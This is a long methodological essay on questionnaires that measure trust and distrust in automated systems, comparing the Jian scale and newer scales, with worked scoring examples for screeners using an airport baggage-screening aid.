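In all, 157 people took part in the three studies, and none of them used a machine. Jian and colleagues asked about automated systems in general, not about any particular system the participants knew. But they worded the form to ask for a person's feelings or impressions "while operating a machine".

Comparing words is also a different task from describing a machine. "Cruel" and "harm" are close in meaning, but a baggage-screening aid can do harm by missing a bomb without being cruel. Words with different meanings, such as "fast" and "accurate", may get matching ratings when people describe a real machine, if good machines tend to be both. So statements built from a cluster of similar words will not necessarily get similar answers.

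One of Jian and colleagues' main conclusions was that people think of trust in machines much as they think of trust in people. They inferred this from the trees for the three headings, which put the words in much the same order, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. They may be right, but the participants could also have been comparing the ordinary meanings of the words and paying little attention to the heading, especially after 300 pairs.

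The 1998 report does include a figure for reliability, but it concerns the word ratings and not the scale. Jian and colleagues looked at how much the average similarity ratings changed as they added each new participant:

S(n) = the sum, over all 435 pairs, of (average after n people − average after n − 1 people)²

For trust in automated systems, the index S(n) fell from 450 with the second person to 3.2 with the tenth, and the researchers concluded that ten people were enough. But the index has to shrink as the number of people grows, because a tenth person can move an average only a tenth of the way towards their own rating. If everyone had clicked at random, S(n) would still have fallen from about 870 to about 19. The reported value of 3.2 is well below 19, so the participants did agree to some extent, but it does not show whether a screener would answer the twelve statements consistently.

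Researchers at George Mason University maintain the HRI Scale Database, which rates scales used in research on human-robot interaction against 13 criteria for sound development and reporting. The Jian scale meets six of them, a rating of 46%. The database's reviewers found no definition of trust in Jian and colleagues' paper, no estimate of the scale's reliability and no test of its validity. They also noted that Jian and colleagues had tested words but published statements, without reporting how they turned the words into statements, and that it was unclear whether anyone had tested the statements.

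The reviewers also worried that the clusters behind the twelve statements seem to match the tree for trust between people. This is probably only because the captions on the two tree diagrams were swapped. Jian and colleagues write that "fidelity" stood alone for trust between people and was paired with "loyalty" for automated systems, but the diagrams show the reverse.

Jian and colleagues called their scale "proposed" and described an experiment that was still needed to test it, in which researchers would make a machine perform worse and see whether people both relied on it less and gave it lower ratings. They also suggested checking whether ratings respond consistently across people and over time. Later researchers have analysed answers to the twelve statements, largely to find out whether they form one score or two, but the scale was popular long before this was settled.

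No theory of how trust forms connects the items, either. Five statements begin with "I" and concern the person's own state, such as confidence or wariness. The other seven describe the machine, so most of them are about perceived trustworthiness. Familiarity is neither a state of this kind nor a perception of trustworthiness. In Hoff and Bashir's terms, it is closer to a source of learned trust.

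### A skew towards favourable ratings

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, tested the scale for bias and concluded that the original version skews responses towards positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports in which researchers had used the scale unaltered, so the bias may affect a good deal of the literature.

The wording of the unfavourable statements might be part of the reason. Researchers who want a single trust score usually reverse those ratings, so that a 1 for "The system is deceptive" counts as a 7. A screener with no strong opinion of the baggage aid might give most statements a 4, but give a 1 to the three about deception, underhanded behaviour and harmful outcomes because he doesn't think software that draws red frames can intend to deceive or harm anyone. After the reversal, he has three 7s and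 nine 4s, an average of 4.75. His trust score is 0.75 points above the midpoint only because he found three of the statements slightly silly.

The order of the statements may matter as well, because early answers can affect later ones. The original form puts the five unfavourable statements first. An online survey can shuffle the statements for each person, so that the first few may still influence later answers but won't push everyone the same way. On paper, the head of security could at least mix favourable and unfavourable statements, and she should then use the same form every time.

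Because of the skew, she should not read much into where an average falls on the scale. The certified screeners tested by Chavaillaz and colleagues averaged just above the midpoint, which is weak evidence that they trusted the system more than they distrusted it. Comparisons between groups, or between March and June, are safer as long as the skew is about the same in both sets of scores.

### Rewording the items

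Few researchers study something that its users would call "the system", so many change the wording. "The system is reliable" becomes "The AI is reliable" or "The robot is reliable". The change is often harmless, but researchers who make it tend to keep citing the original paper as if its limited evidence covered the new version. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which looks at how researchers have used this scale, warns that altering the components of a validated survey can easily invalidate it.

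At the airport, "the system" could mean the software, the whole X-ray machine or the checkpoint with its trays and belts. "The baggage aid" is clearer, and screeners give more useful answers when they are thinking about the right object. "The AI" points more clearly to the software, but it may also make them think of everything they have read about AI. After two weeks on the lane, Ines could honestly agree that she is familiar with "the AI" because she uses a chatbot at home.

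An item with the same wording can also mean different things in different settings. "The system provides security" came from a cluster containing only one word. It might suggest a feeling of safety to the driver of a self-steering car. A baggage screener will probably read it as a question about how many weapons the screening aid finds, because providing security is the aid's job.

Rewriting half the items in a published scale without testing them is close to using a home-made scale. A simple test is to give the old wording to a random half of the respondents and the new wording to the other half. If the averages and the correlations between items are about the same in both halves, the change has probably done no harm, though it takes a fairly large sample to be sure. With only forty screeners, the head of security would learn more by asking five of them what they thought each statement meant.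 Scharowski et al. (2025) went much further, testing the Jian scale for AI with 1,485 people.

### Scales that start from a theory

In *Measuring Human-Computer Trust*, Madsen and Gregor (2000) divided trust into a part based on thinking and a part based on feeling. Their 25 items cover perceived reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment, the last two of which belong to the feeling part. For one attachment item, people report whether they would feel a sense of loss if the system became unavailable.

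According to Aalto University's *Human Computer trust*, a short guide to the scale, the feeling items are the strongest indicators of trust, but nobody had reported a full validation of the scale. The finding about feeling fits the theory of Lee and See, who also thought feeling had the greatest influence on trust. Attachment is still an odd thing to ask about a baggage aid. A screener might miss the aid when it is switched off because his shift goes faster with it on, which would be a reason to use it whether or not he trusted it.

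Körber (2018) followed Mayer and colleagues more closely. He adapted their definition of trust to automated systems and wrote a 19-item questionnaire to measure it, mainly for self-driving cars. Six items are about reliability and competence ("The system works reliably"), four about whether the person can understand and predict the system, two about the developers, three about propensity to trust, and two about experience with similar systems. Only two items, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system", measure trust itself.

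Körber's questionnaire could distinguish Ines from Tom even if both gave the same answer to "I trust the system", because it also includes items about machines in general, such as "Automated systems generally work well". The Jian scale has one item on familiarity and none on a person's general tendency to trust machines. Körber's questionnaire also has a better item on purpose, since "The developers take my well-being seriously" is clearly about people.

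The advantage disappears if someone averages all 19 answers, since 17 of them are about things that lead to trust or go with it. In the HRI Scale Database's review, *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), the questionnaire meets eight of the 13 criteria, including tests of reliability and validity. It fails the criterion that the items capture trust as the author defines it. The reviewers also found that two items were added after the analysis, so the reported statistics do not cover the complete version.

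The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) is about half as long. Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2020) based its nine items on research into how trust forms. Four items are about understanding ("I understand the system's limitations") and five are about performance ("The system performs consistently"). The researchers tested it on a group of people with links to the military and a group of civilians. In both groups, the items split into understanding and performance, as expected, and the scores predicted scores on measures of related ideas.

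No item in TOAST contains the word "trust". The closest is about feeling comfortable relying on the system's information. This avoids some vagueness, but a person can understand a machine well without trusting it. If screeners learn from the supplier that the aid misses a quarter of bombs, they will understand its limitations better and should probably trust it less. Their understanding score would go up, and the average of all nine items might not change.

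In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing (2022) tested TOAST on 294 people recruited online. Participants sorted boxes that held either live cartridges or empty casings, and an automated assistant named Helper offered to sort the boxes for them. Helper was right 90% of the time for half the participants and 60% of the time for the other half. In the first part of the experiment, participants decided about each box separately. TOAST scores fell among people with the less accurate Helper and stayed level among people with the more accurate one, as they should have.

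In the second part, people had to hand over four boxes at a time or sort all four themselves, and the penalty for each error ranged from 1 to 100 points. Scores now fell by about the same amount in both groups, even though neither group's Helper had changed. Porter and Fealing suggest that people may have disliked being unable to change their minds box by box, or may have seen Helper's performance differently. If the first explanation is right, the scores partly reflected the rules for using Helper.

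They had also expected final TOAST scores to predict reliance, but the correlation was −0.03. They measured reliance as a slope, which showed how much more often a person took over the sorting as the penalty rose. Someone who always used Helper and someone who never did would both have a slope of zero. The correlation therefore shows that trust scores did not predict how people responded to higher stakes, but it does not show whether people with higher scores used Helper more.

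### A scale that lets people say a question does not fit

In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, Malle and Ullman (2023) describe starting from a theory with two kinds of trust: trust that an agent can do a task, and trust that it will not put you at risk. They gathered 62 words and phrases for qualities such as "skilled" and "honest", and asked people to place each one between the two kinds. To their surprise, the ratings fitted four groups better than two, and they labelled the four groups capable, reliable, ethical and sincere. They then asked people to sort 32 trust words and five unrelated ones into bins for those four qualities, plus a bin for anything else. For the words that fitted each bin best, between 51% and 88% of people agreed on the bin.

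The first version of the scale has 16 items, four for each of four qualities. Ullman suspected that benevolence was missing, so for his dissertation he asked 92 people to sort 41 words into two to six groups, without telling them what the groups were. Although two groups would have been less work, 74% made at least four. The names they gave their groups matched the four earlier qualities and benevolence. The second version therefore has 20 items for five qualities: reliable, competent, ethical, transparent and benevolent.

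Like Jian and colleagues, Malle and Ullman asked people to judge words. But they kept words or short phrases, such as "dependable" or "has goodwill", as the scale's items instead of writing statements. They state that the scale measures perceived trustworthiness, and it has no item on willingness to take a risk.

In *MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, 2019), a person rates each item from 0 (not at all) to 7 (very) or marks it "Does Not Fit". Ullman and Malle tell researchers to treat "Does Not Fit" as a missing answer. Suppose a screener rates the aid 6 for "reliable", 5 for "predictable" and 5 for "someone you can count on", and marks "consistent" as not fitting. His reliability score is the average of the three ratings, 5.3. If the form had no such option and he wrote 0 because the question made no sense to him, his score would be 4, which would make it look as if he doubted the aid. Ullman and Malle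 also recommend presenting the items in blocks of four, one from each quality, so that similar items are not next to each other.

People do use a "not applicable" option when they have one. Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Can you trust your trust measure?*, added two such answers to common trust questionnaires, one for this particular robot and one for robots in general. People chose them mostly for items about social qualities. The items they thought inapplicable to all robots changed with the context, so a researcher can't decide in advance which items to cut. Average scores did not differ significantly with and without the options. That is reassuring about averages in older studies, but you can't tell from an average whether some people were rating a quality they did not think the machine could have. The head of security should report how many screeners opted out of each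 item. If 35 of her 40 screeners say that "ethical" does not fit, the average describes only the other five, not the workforce.

The evidence that the five qualities are separate is mixed. Malle and Ullman report that the scores for them often correlate above 0.5 and that analyses of people's ratings typically find only two factors. They suggest that people may draw finer distinctions between words than between the qualities of a given robot, and the same doubt applies to the Jian scale. But in the last study of Ullman's dissertation, news about an agent's kindness changed its benevolence score more than its other scores. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that people in this kind of validation only read descriptions of what a robot did. The scale might work less well when a robot is physically present.

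The first version scores 62% in the HRI Scale Database and the second only 23%, because the paper on the second refers readers to the dissertation for most of the details. The lower score is a fair rating of the paper but a poor guide to the scale, which is presumably why the database includes a warning not to rely on the ratings alone. Körber's scale also scores 62%, but for different reasons. He reported a test of validity but did not retest the factor structure, while in *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) the reviewers credit Malle and Ullman with retesting the factor structure but not with testing validity.

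### Choosing a scale

The head of security does not need to wait for a scale made specially for X-ray software. Esterwood, Bhatti and Robert found no compelling reason, without further evidence, to think that each type of agent needs its own measure. Specialised scales keep appearing, however. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, for instance, presents a scale for large language models and reports an internal consistency of 0.90. That scale may suit language models very well, but its high internal consistency is not a reason to use it for baggage-screening software.

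| Scale | Items | What they cover | A good reason to choose it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian scale | 12 | Favourable and unfavourable statements, with no theory behind them | Comparison with earlier studies, including those of baggage screeners | Skew towards favourable ratings; statements that imply motives; familiarity counted as trust |
| Madsen and Gregor | 25 | Reliability, competence, understandability, faith, attachment | People have used an advisory system long enough to have feelings about it | Length; thin evidence of validity |
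| Körber | 19 | Beliefs about the system and its developers, experience, propensity, trust | Separating trust in this system from a liking for machines | Averaging everything; only two items on trust itself |
| TOAST | 9 | Understanding and performance | Evaluating a briefing or training course, with little time to ask | Better understanding may be a reason to trust less |
| Malle and Ullman, second version | 20 | Reliable, competent, ethical, transparent, benevolent | A machine that talks or seems to have intentions | Measures perceived trustworthiness; tested largely on written descriptions |

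For most purposes at the airport, Körber's questionnaire looks like the best start, as long as she reports its groups of items separately. If she wants to compare her screeners with those in published experiments, she needs the Jian scale with its wording unchanged. Malle and Ullman let researchers use only the subscales that suit the machine. For the baggage aid, the reliability and competence items would make an eight-item short form. Screeners would probably mark most of the moral items "Does Not Fit".

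Some signs of a poorly chosen questionnaire appear as soon as a few people try it. Screeners may ask who a statement is about, or laugh at it. They may tick the same high number all the way down, rating the aid as both very reliable and very deceptive. Other signs take longer to appear, such as scores that stay level after an update that everyone on the lanes has noticed. Some are visible before anyone answers a question. If a scale was chosen because other people cite it, or so many words have been changed that only the title is left, the published evidence for it will be of little use.

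## Scoring the answers as one number or several

Two screeners, Ana and Ben, fill in the Jian scale for the baggage aid. Ana gives a 4 to every statement. Ben gives a 6 to each of the five unfavourable statements, so he strongly agrees that the aid is deceptive and that he is wary of it. But he also gives a 5 to the first four favourable statements and a 6 to the last three, one of which is "I can trust the system".

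A researcher who wants one trust score reverses the unfavourable ratings by subtracting each from 8 and averages all twelve ratings. Ana's 4s stay the same. Ben's five 6s become 2s, and his average is (5 × 2 + 4 × 5 + 3 × 6) ÷ 12 = 4.0, the same as Ana's. A researcher who wants two scores averages each group separately without reversing any ratings.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| One score, with the unfavourable ratings reversed | 4.0 | 4.0 |
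| Trust score (seven favourable statements) | 4.0 | 5.43 |
| Distrust score (five unfavourable statements) | 4.0 | 6.0 |

The head of security would conclude from the single score that she has two lukewarm screeners. Ana may be lukewarm, or she may have no opinion yet. Ben has firm opinions, some favorable and some unfavorable. He might count on the aid to find explosives but suspect that management uses its log to check up on him. Better detection figures might help Ana make up her mind, but they would not address Ben's suspicion. Published averages have the same problem. Nobody can tell from the average in the experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues how many of the certified screeners were like Ana and how many were like Ben.

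Ben may also tend to choose high numbers whatever the question. Scoring trust and distrust separately is useful only if they are separate attitudes that a person can hold at once, and researchers disagree about whether they are.

### Opposite words and opposite attitudes

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites because of the word ratings behind their scale. Across the 96 words, average trust and distrust ratings correlated at −0.96 for trust in general, and at −0.95 for both trust between people and trust in automated systems. The square of −0.95 is about 0.90, so they reasoned that any other factor could explain at most 10% of the variance.

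Their evidence shows that the words have opposite meanings. For example, "honesty" is about as close to trust as it is far from distrust. But this doesn't rule out a person both trusting and distrusting a particular machine. People would probably rate "laughter" and "tears" at opposite ends of a happiness scale, yet many parents both laugh and cry at their child's wedding.

The study could not have tested this, because each person rated the words for only trust or only distrust. The correlations also use averages over about twenty people, which smooth out individual disagreements and make a correlation close to −1 more likely.

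### Testing one factor against two

A better test is to have people rate a particular system and see how their answers correlate. Researchers usually do this with confirmatory factor analysis, in which they state in advance which factor each item belongs to. The software then estimates each item's loading, which is how strongly the item reflects its factor. If two items share a factor, then under the model their correlation should equal the product of their loadings.

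Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) fitted both kinds of model to the Jian scale in *To Trust or Distrust AI*. In their one-factor model, the statements about deception and underhanded behaviour had loadings of 0.59 and 0.48, giving a predicted correlation between them of only 0.28. When the five unfavourable statements had their own factor, the loadings rose to 0.74 and 0.68, and the predicted correlation to 0.50.

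Fit indices summarise how far such predictions are from the real data. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much of the misfit the model removes compared with a model in which no items correlate. A CFI of 1 is perfect. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit and adjusts for the model's complexity, so adding a factor does not automatically improve it. The standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) measures the typical gap between predicted and observed correlations. For both the RMSEA and the SRMR, 0 is perfect.

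Spain, Bustamante and Bliss (2008) ran an early test of this kind in *Towards an empirically developed scale for system trust*. Sixty students did a monitoring task with an automated aid and filled in the Jian scale after each of three trials. The best-fitting model had two factors that were allowed to correlate. Sixty people is a small sample for this method. By one rule of thumb, a model needs twenty observations for each number it estimates. A two-factor model of twelve items estimates 25 numbers (twelve loadings, twelve error terms and the correlation between the factors), so it would need 500 observations.

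Scharowski and colleagues had a large enough sample, with 1,485 Americans. Each person watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, and the AI behaved well in one and badly in the other. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. The good chatbot answered easy questions correctly, while the bad one gave wrong answers, such as that 50 is bigger than 5,000. After each video, people filled in the Jian scale, with "the AI" in place of "the system".

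| Index | Threshold for good fit | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | 0.95 or higher | 0.887 | 0.952 |
| SRMR | 0.08 or lower | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| RMSEA | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |

Two factors clearly describe these answers better than one. But the two-factor model's RMSEA of 0.103 is still well above the threshold that Scharowski and colleagues had set, so the model doesn't fully account for the answers.

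Trust and distrust scores in this study correlated at −0.70. Scharowski and colleagues contrast this with the −0.95 that Jian and colleagues found, but the older figure is a correlation across words and the newer one is across people's answers, so the difference means little. Part of the −0.70 comes from the videos, since a car that seems to ignore a pedestrian lowers trust and raises distrust in almost everyone. The means and standard deviations in the paper imply that the correlation among people who had watched the same video was only about −0.46. This figure is more relevant to an airport where all the screeners use the same aid. If it holds there, the head of security could not confidently predict a screener's distrust score from his trust score.

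In *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) analysed 503 questionnaires from six US Army studies in which people worked with an autonomous agent to find targets in a simulation. The answers again formed two factors. With the unfavourable ratings reversed, the factors correlated at 0.56, or at 0.69 when they used only each person's first questionnaire.

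They then reanalysed one of the studies, in which 20 people worked with four versions of the agent, to see what two scores would add. With one score, trust was significantly lower for a version that made people fill in its missing reasoning than for one that filled it in for them. Using two scores weakened the evidence for an effect, as the fall in trust was only marginally significant and distrust did not change significantly. Wright and colleagues still favour two scores, partly because the errors people noticed were related to trust for all four versions but to distrust for only one. With 20 people, though, a real correlation can easily fail to reach significance.

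In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion from similar results. In their first study, 270 people read about a self-driving car, a shopping assistant or a medical app that had worked well or badly. An exploratory factor analysis, in which software groups the statements, found one factor for the favourable statements and another for four of the five unfavourable ones. The fifth, "I am wary of the system", loaded on both. That makes sense, because people can trust a tool to do its job and still be wary of it, as with a chainsaw.

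In a second study, 270 people read about systems that had been honest or dishonest, such as an assistant that put sponsored phone plans at the top of its list. A two-factor model fitted fairly well when the wary statement was grouped with the unfavourable ones (CFI 0.96, RMSEA 0.09), and somewhat less well when it was grouped with the favourable ones (CFI 0.94, RMSEA 0.11). McGrath and colleagues do not report a one-factor model for comparison.

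They nevertheless average all twelve ratings into one score. They say they cannot rule out that the second factor comes from reverse scoring, or that trust and distrust are both parts of a broader attitude. They also cite the scale's high internal consistency (0.94) as a sign that the items measure something similar. This last reason is weak, because a scale with two distinct factors can also have high internal consistency. If ratings within each group of statements correlated at 0.7 and ratings from different groups at 0.4, there would be two distinct factors, but the internal consistency of all twelve items would still be 0.93.

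### A factor made of wording

The original form lists five distrust statements, all unfavourable, followed by seven trust statements, all favourable. If the answers split into two groups, the cause could be the difference between distrust and trust, the wording, or the order.

Wording can create a factor in several ways. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. Some do not notice when the statements switch between favourable and unfavourable. Others may reject every accusation against software as silly. Each habit makes the answers to the unfavourable statements vary together for reasons unrelated to distrust.

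Zhang, Noor and Savalei (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Reverse Worded Items on the Factor Structure*, found the same effect in another questionnaire, an 18-item scale of how much people enjoy thinking. They rewrote it in several versions, from one with no reversed items to one with every item reversed. The number and type of reversed items affected the factor structure, although every version asked about the same subject.

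*Trust in close relationships revisited* reports a factor made up entirely of negatively worded items about romantic partners, and its authors discarded it. *Psychometric evaluation of the Trust in Science and Scientists Scale* recommends dropping negatively worded items because it is a mistake to assume that they measure the same thing as positively worded ones. Researchers in several fields have seen much the same pattern, but some interpret the second factor as distrust while others treat it as a nuisance.

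Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that wording has distorted scales of usability and of how websites look. They reply that nobody had a theoretical reason to expect two factors in those cases, whereas there is a good theory of distrust. The theory makes a second factor less surprising, but it can't show that the factor in these answers is distrust, because the wording explanation predicts the same factor.

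They also offer evidence from emotions. Trust scores correlated at 0.41 with positive feelings and −0.32 with negative ones. Distrust scores correlated at 0.46 with negative feelings but only −0.17 with positive ones. If distrust were just the opposite of trust, its correlations should be the same size as those of trust, with the signs reversed. However, a habit of ticking high numbers could also produce this pattern, because it would push all four correlations upwards, making the positive ones stronger and bringing the negative ones closer to zero.

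To separate distrust from the effect of wording, a researcher would have to write statements about both trust and distrust, and word some of each positively and some negatively. These wordings for the baggage aid are only examples.

| | Agreeing is favourable to the aid | Agreeing is unfavourable to the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in its work | "The aid is reliable" | "The aid is unreliable" |
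| Suspicion of harm or deceit | "The aid is honest about what it records" | "The aid is deceptive" |

If each cell has several statements, shown in a random order for each person, the two explanations predict different groupings of the answers. The answers should group by column if the second factor is wording, and by row if it is distrust, so that "honest about what it records" goes with "deceptive" once the researcher has reversed one of them. Both could well contribute, and a model with factors for content and wording could estimate how much each does. None of the studies of the Jian scale described here did this.

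Another approach is to look for an event that changes only one of the scores. The videos changed both, with the bad AI lowering trust and raising distrust by similar amounts. For the chatbot, average trust was 4.57 after the good video and 2.00 after the bad one, while average distrust was 2.31 and 4.81. At the airport, news that managers were reading the aid's log might raise distrust without changing anyone's opinion of how well the aid finds bombs. The wording of the questions could not easily explain that result.

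### The case for and against a separate distrust

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that trust and distrust both help people cope with uncertainty. People who trust stop considering the bad outcomes and so can act, while people who distrust concentrate on those outcomes and so take precautions. Luhmann also thought that trust is calm and distrust is charged with negative emotion. In the 1990s, Lewicki and colleagues developed this idea, linking trust to hope, faith and confidence, and distrust to fear, scepticism and cynicism. Someone who feels no fear does not necessarily feel hope, so on their view a person can be high on both trust and distrust, low on both, or high on one and low on the other.

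A person low on both trust and distrust has no basis for either, like someone who has never used a chatbot. On a single trust scale, that person would be hard to tell apart from someone the chatbot had repeatedly let down. Scharowski and colleagues think the distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. A developer can respond to low trust by making the system more trustworthy, and to high distrust by removing whatever makes people suspicious.

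Schoorman, Mayer and Davis, who wrote the 1995 model of trust at work, still defended treating trust and distrust as a single continuum in 2007. If trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, as they define it, its lowest point is a refusal to take any risk, and a separate concept of distrust adds little.

Another objection is that people who seem to hold both attitudes may be thinking about different things. Scharowski and colleagues illustrate high trust with high distrust by describing someone who trusts a chatbot to write poems but not to provide accurate scientific literature. One trust rating for poems and another for references would describe that person well, without assuming two attitudes towards one thing. Ben might likewise trust the aid to find explosives but distrust what happens to its log. If so, the head of security would learn more from two precise questions than from a trust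 score and a distrust score for "the system".

Two scores also do not always identify people who know nothing. Ana might have given a 4 to everything because she had no idea, which would put her in the middle on both scores rather than low on both. A "don't know" option would identify such people more directly.

The argument about different tasks seems the stronger one for a machine with a narrow job. It is less convincing for feelings about a system as a whole, since people sometimes feel both drawn to something and uneasy about it without being able to say which part worries them.

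### Emotion and competence in newer scales

Researchers who study generative AI, which produces text or images, have also divided trust in another way. In Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, the Human-AI Trust Scale has 22 items, chosen from a pool of 72 with the help of surveys in China and the United States. The items form four factors:

- affective trust, an emotional attachment ("AI is my close friend")
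- competence trust ("The AI is reliable")
- benevolence and integrity, which covers things like being able to confide in the AI
- perceived risk, which Sun and colleagues interpret as distrust

The four-factor model fitted well in a second sample of 1,426 people, with a CFI of 0.956 and an RMSEA of 0.055. Affective and competence trust correlated at 0.59, so people who think an AI does good work often feel close to it, but not always.

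The scale is less helpful on distrust. Four of its five risk items come from the unfavourable half of the Jian scale, and the fifth is "It is risky to interact with AI". All of the newer scale's other items are favourable to AI. The perceived-risk factor therefore has the same problem as the Jian scale's second factor.

Sun and colleagues also used latent profile analysis, which groups people with similar scores, and settled on six groups. The largest group, 53.7% of people, had high trust of every kind and low perceived risk. Another 6.0% thought AI was competent but felt no closeness to it. A single average would put this second group somewhere in the middle, although they might rely on AI heavily for work. Only 3.7%, about 53 people, combined high trust with high perceived risk, as Ben does.

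That small group is the best evidence here that some people both trust and distrust the same technology. Its members used AI for emotional support more than people with moderate scores did, which suggests that the group is real, perhaps made up of people who confide in a chatbot but worry about what happens to what they tell it. But someone who agreed with almost every statement would end up in the same group. Even if all 53 members do both trust and distrust the technology, the combination is uncommon.

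A two-factor model can fit the data well even when its two scores measure nearly the same thing. In *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) developed a six-item scale for trust in the models behind chatbots. It has one factor for emotional closeness and one for what they call reliance, measured by people's answers rather than their behaviour. The fit was excellent (CFI 0.995, RMSEA 0.046), but the two factors correlated at 0.94, so each could predict 88% of the variance in the other. Earlier in the paper, De Duro and colleagues had treated a correlation below 0.85 as a sign that both factors were worth keeping. One score from this scale would be enough for most purposes.

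The number of dimensions may also depend on experience. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) reports two dimensions among people who had not used a product and three among people who had, and the three matched Lee and See's theory. Perhaps people need to use a machine before they can tell its performance from its purpose. But the two groups rated different products, so the products may explain the difference.

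### What to calculate and what to report

For the Jian scale, the head of security should calculate two scores. The trust score is the average of statements 6 to 12, and the distrust score is the average of statements 1 to 5 without reversing them. Scharowski and colleagues recommend this and strongly advise against combining the two scores.

She does not have to believe that distrust is a separate attitude to do this. Anyone who has the two scores can work out the single one:

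single score = (7 × trust + 5 × (8 − distrust)) ÷ 12

For Ben, this gives (7 × 5.43 + 5 × 2) ÷ 12 = 4.0. Without the weights of 7 and 5, the average of his trust score and reversed distrust score would be 3.7. Readers can't recover the two scores from a published average.

The single score is still worth reporting beside the separate trust and distrust scores, because older studies often used it and it partly corrects for people's tendency to agree with every statement. If a screener's habit of agreeing adds one point to all twelve ratings, his trust and distrust scores both rise by a full point, but his single score rises by only 0.17. The researcher should decide which score she will use to judge the aid before collecting any answers, so she cannot pick the most flattering one afterwards.

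The researcher should separately check whether her results change when she leaves out the familiarity statement, and report it if they do. In the study by Scharowski and colleagues, that statement's loading on the trust factor was only 0.49, which means that it shares about a quarter of its variance with the factor.

High scores on both halves may reflect careless answering rather than mixed feelings. Wright and colleagues discarded questionnaires that gave all twelve statements the same rating, and those in which most answers in the two halves were identical. The first rule would have excluded Ana, and the second would have excluded Ben if he had given one more favourable statement a 6. Such rules remove careless answers, but they also remove people who both trust and distrust a system, so a researcher who uses them has partly decided in advance whether people can do both. With forty screeners,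 it is easier to ask Ben what he meant.

For other questionnaires too, she should report a score for each dimension the developers tested, and combine two only if they are almost interchangeable, like the two halves of the scale by De Duro and colleagues. Forty people are far too few for her to run her own factor analysis.

Her report on the Jian scale could be this short: "Forty screeners rated 'the baggage aid', with the statements in random order. Trust averaged 4.9 (standard deviation 1.1) and distrust 2.8 (1.3). The two correlated at −0.45, though with so few people the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.67 to −0.16. Three screeners scored above 4 on both. The single score across all twelve items, included for comparison with earlier studies, was 5.0."

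## Deciding between one question and many

By the third monthly survey, some of the forty screeners are rushing through the Jian scale as they get ready to leave. A supervisor suggests replacing its twelve statements with one question, "How much do you trust the baggage aid?" Before agreeing, the head of security needs to know what information the survey would lose.

Asking several questions instead of one could help in three ways. Averaging the answers partly cancels out random errors. Several questions can cover more of what people mean by trust. They also let a researcher check whether the answers agree with one another. A questionnaire can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

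### Averaging out random error

Spector, who wrote a guide to making rating scales, gives the example of someone who reads "I dislike my job" too quickly and misses the "dis". On a 7-point scale they might answer 1 instead of 7, which reverses their score if it is the only item. With five items, the same slip would lower their total only from 35 to 29.

Smaller errors average out too. Suppose the correlation between screeners' answers to any two statements about the aid is 0.55 on average. If all the statements measure the same thing and their errors are independent, 55% of the variance in a single answer reflects that thing and 45% is error. Averaging k answers keeps the shared part and divides the error variance by k. This gives the Spearman–Brown formula, where r is the average correlation between two items:

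reliability of k items = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Low reliability makes trust look less closely related to other things than it is. The correlation a researcher can expect to observe is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Suppose trust has a true correlation of 0.30 with an outcome the airport can record without error. The last column below shows how many people a study would need for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

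| Items | Reliability | Expected correlation | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 157 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 109 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.29 | 91 |

Going from one item to three reduces the required sample by 48 people, and adding nine more items reduces it by only another 18. A study of forty screeners would have about a 28% chance of detecting the relationship with one item and 44% with twelve, so it would probably miss the relationship even with the full questionnaire.

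How much the error matters also depends on whether the head of security wants to know about one screener or the whole group. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a reliability of 0.55 implies a typical error of about 1 point. A screener who answers 4 to a single question might well have answered 3 or 5 on another day, so the head of security should not conclude much about him from that answer. Averaging twelve statements reduces the typical error to 0.3 points. Errors also cancel out across people, so in the average of forty screeners the typical error is only 0.16 points with one question and 0.05 with twelve statements.

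All these figures assume independent errors, which is optimistic when people rate twelve similar statements in a row. A screener in a bad mood may rate the aid lower on all of them. *The predictive validity of multiple-item versus single-item measures of the same constructs* (Bergkvist and Rossiter, 2007) describes a calculation by Drolet and Morrison of this effect. If the errors in different items correlate at 0.60, two items provide as much information as 1.25 independent ones, and an infinite number provide only as much as 1.67. By the same arithmetic, twelve items would provide as much as about 1.6. Shared errors also raise the correlations between items, so putting those correlations into the Spearman–Brown formula would give too high a reliability. Averaging also doesn't reduce an error that is the same in every answer, such as a screener's mistaken idea of how far he trusts the aid.

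### Covering more, and checking that the answers agree

A screener might be confident that the aid finds explosives, doubt that it finds knives and worry about who reads its log. A questionnaire can cover each of these separately, but with a single question he has to combine them into one answer, and the head of security can't tell how he did it.

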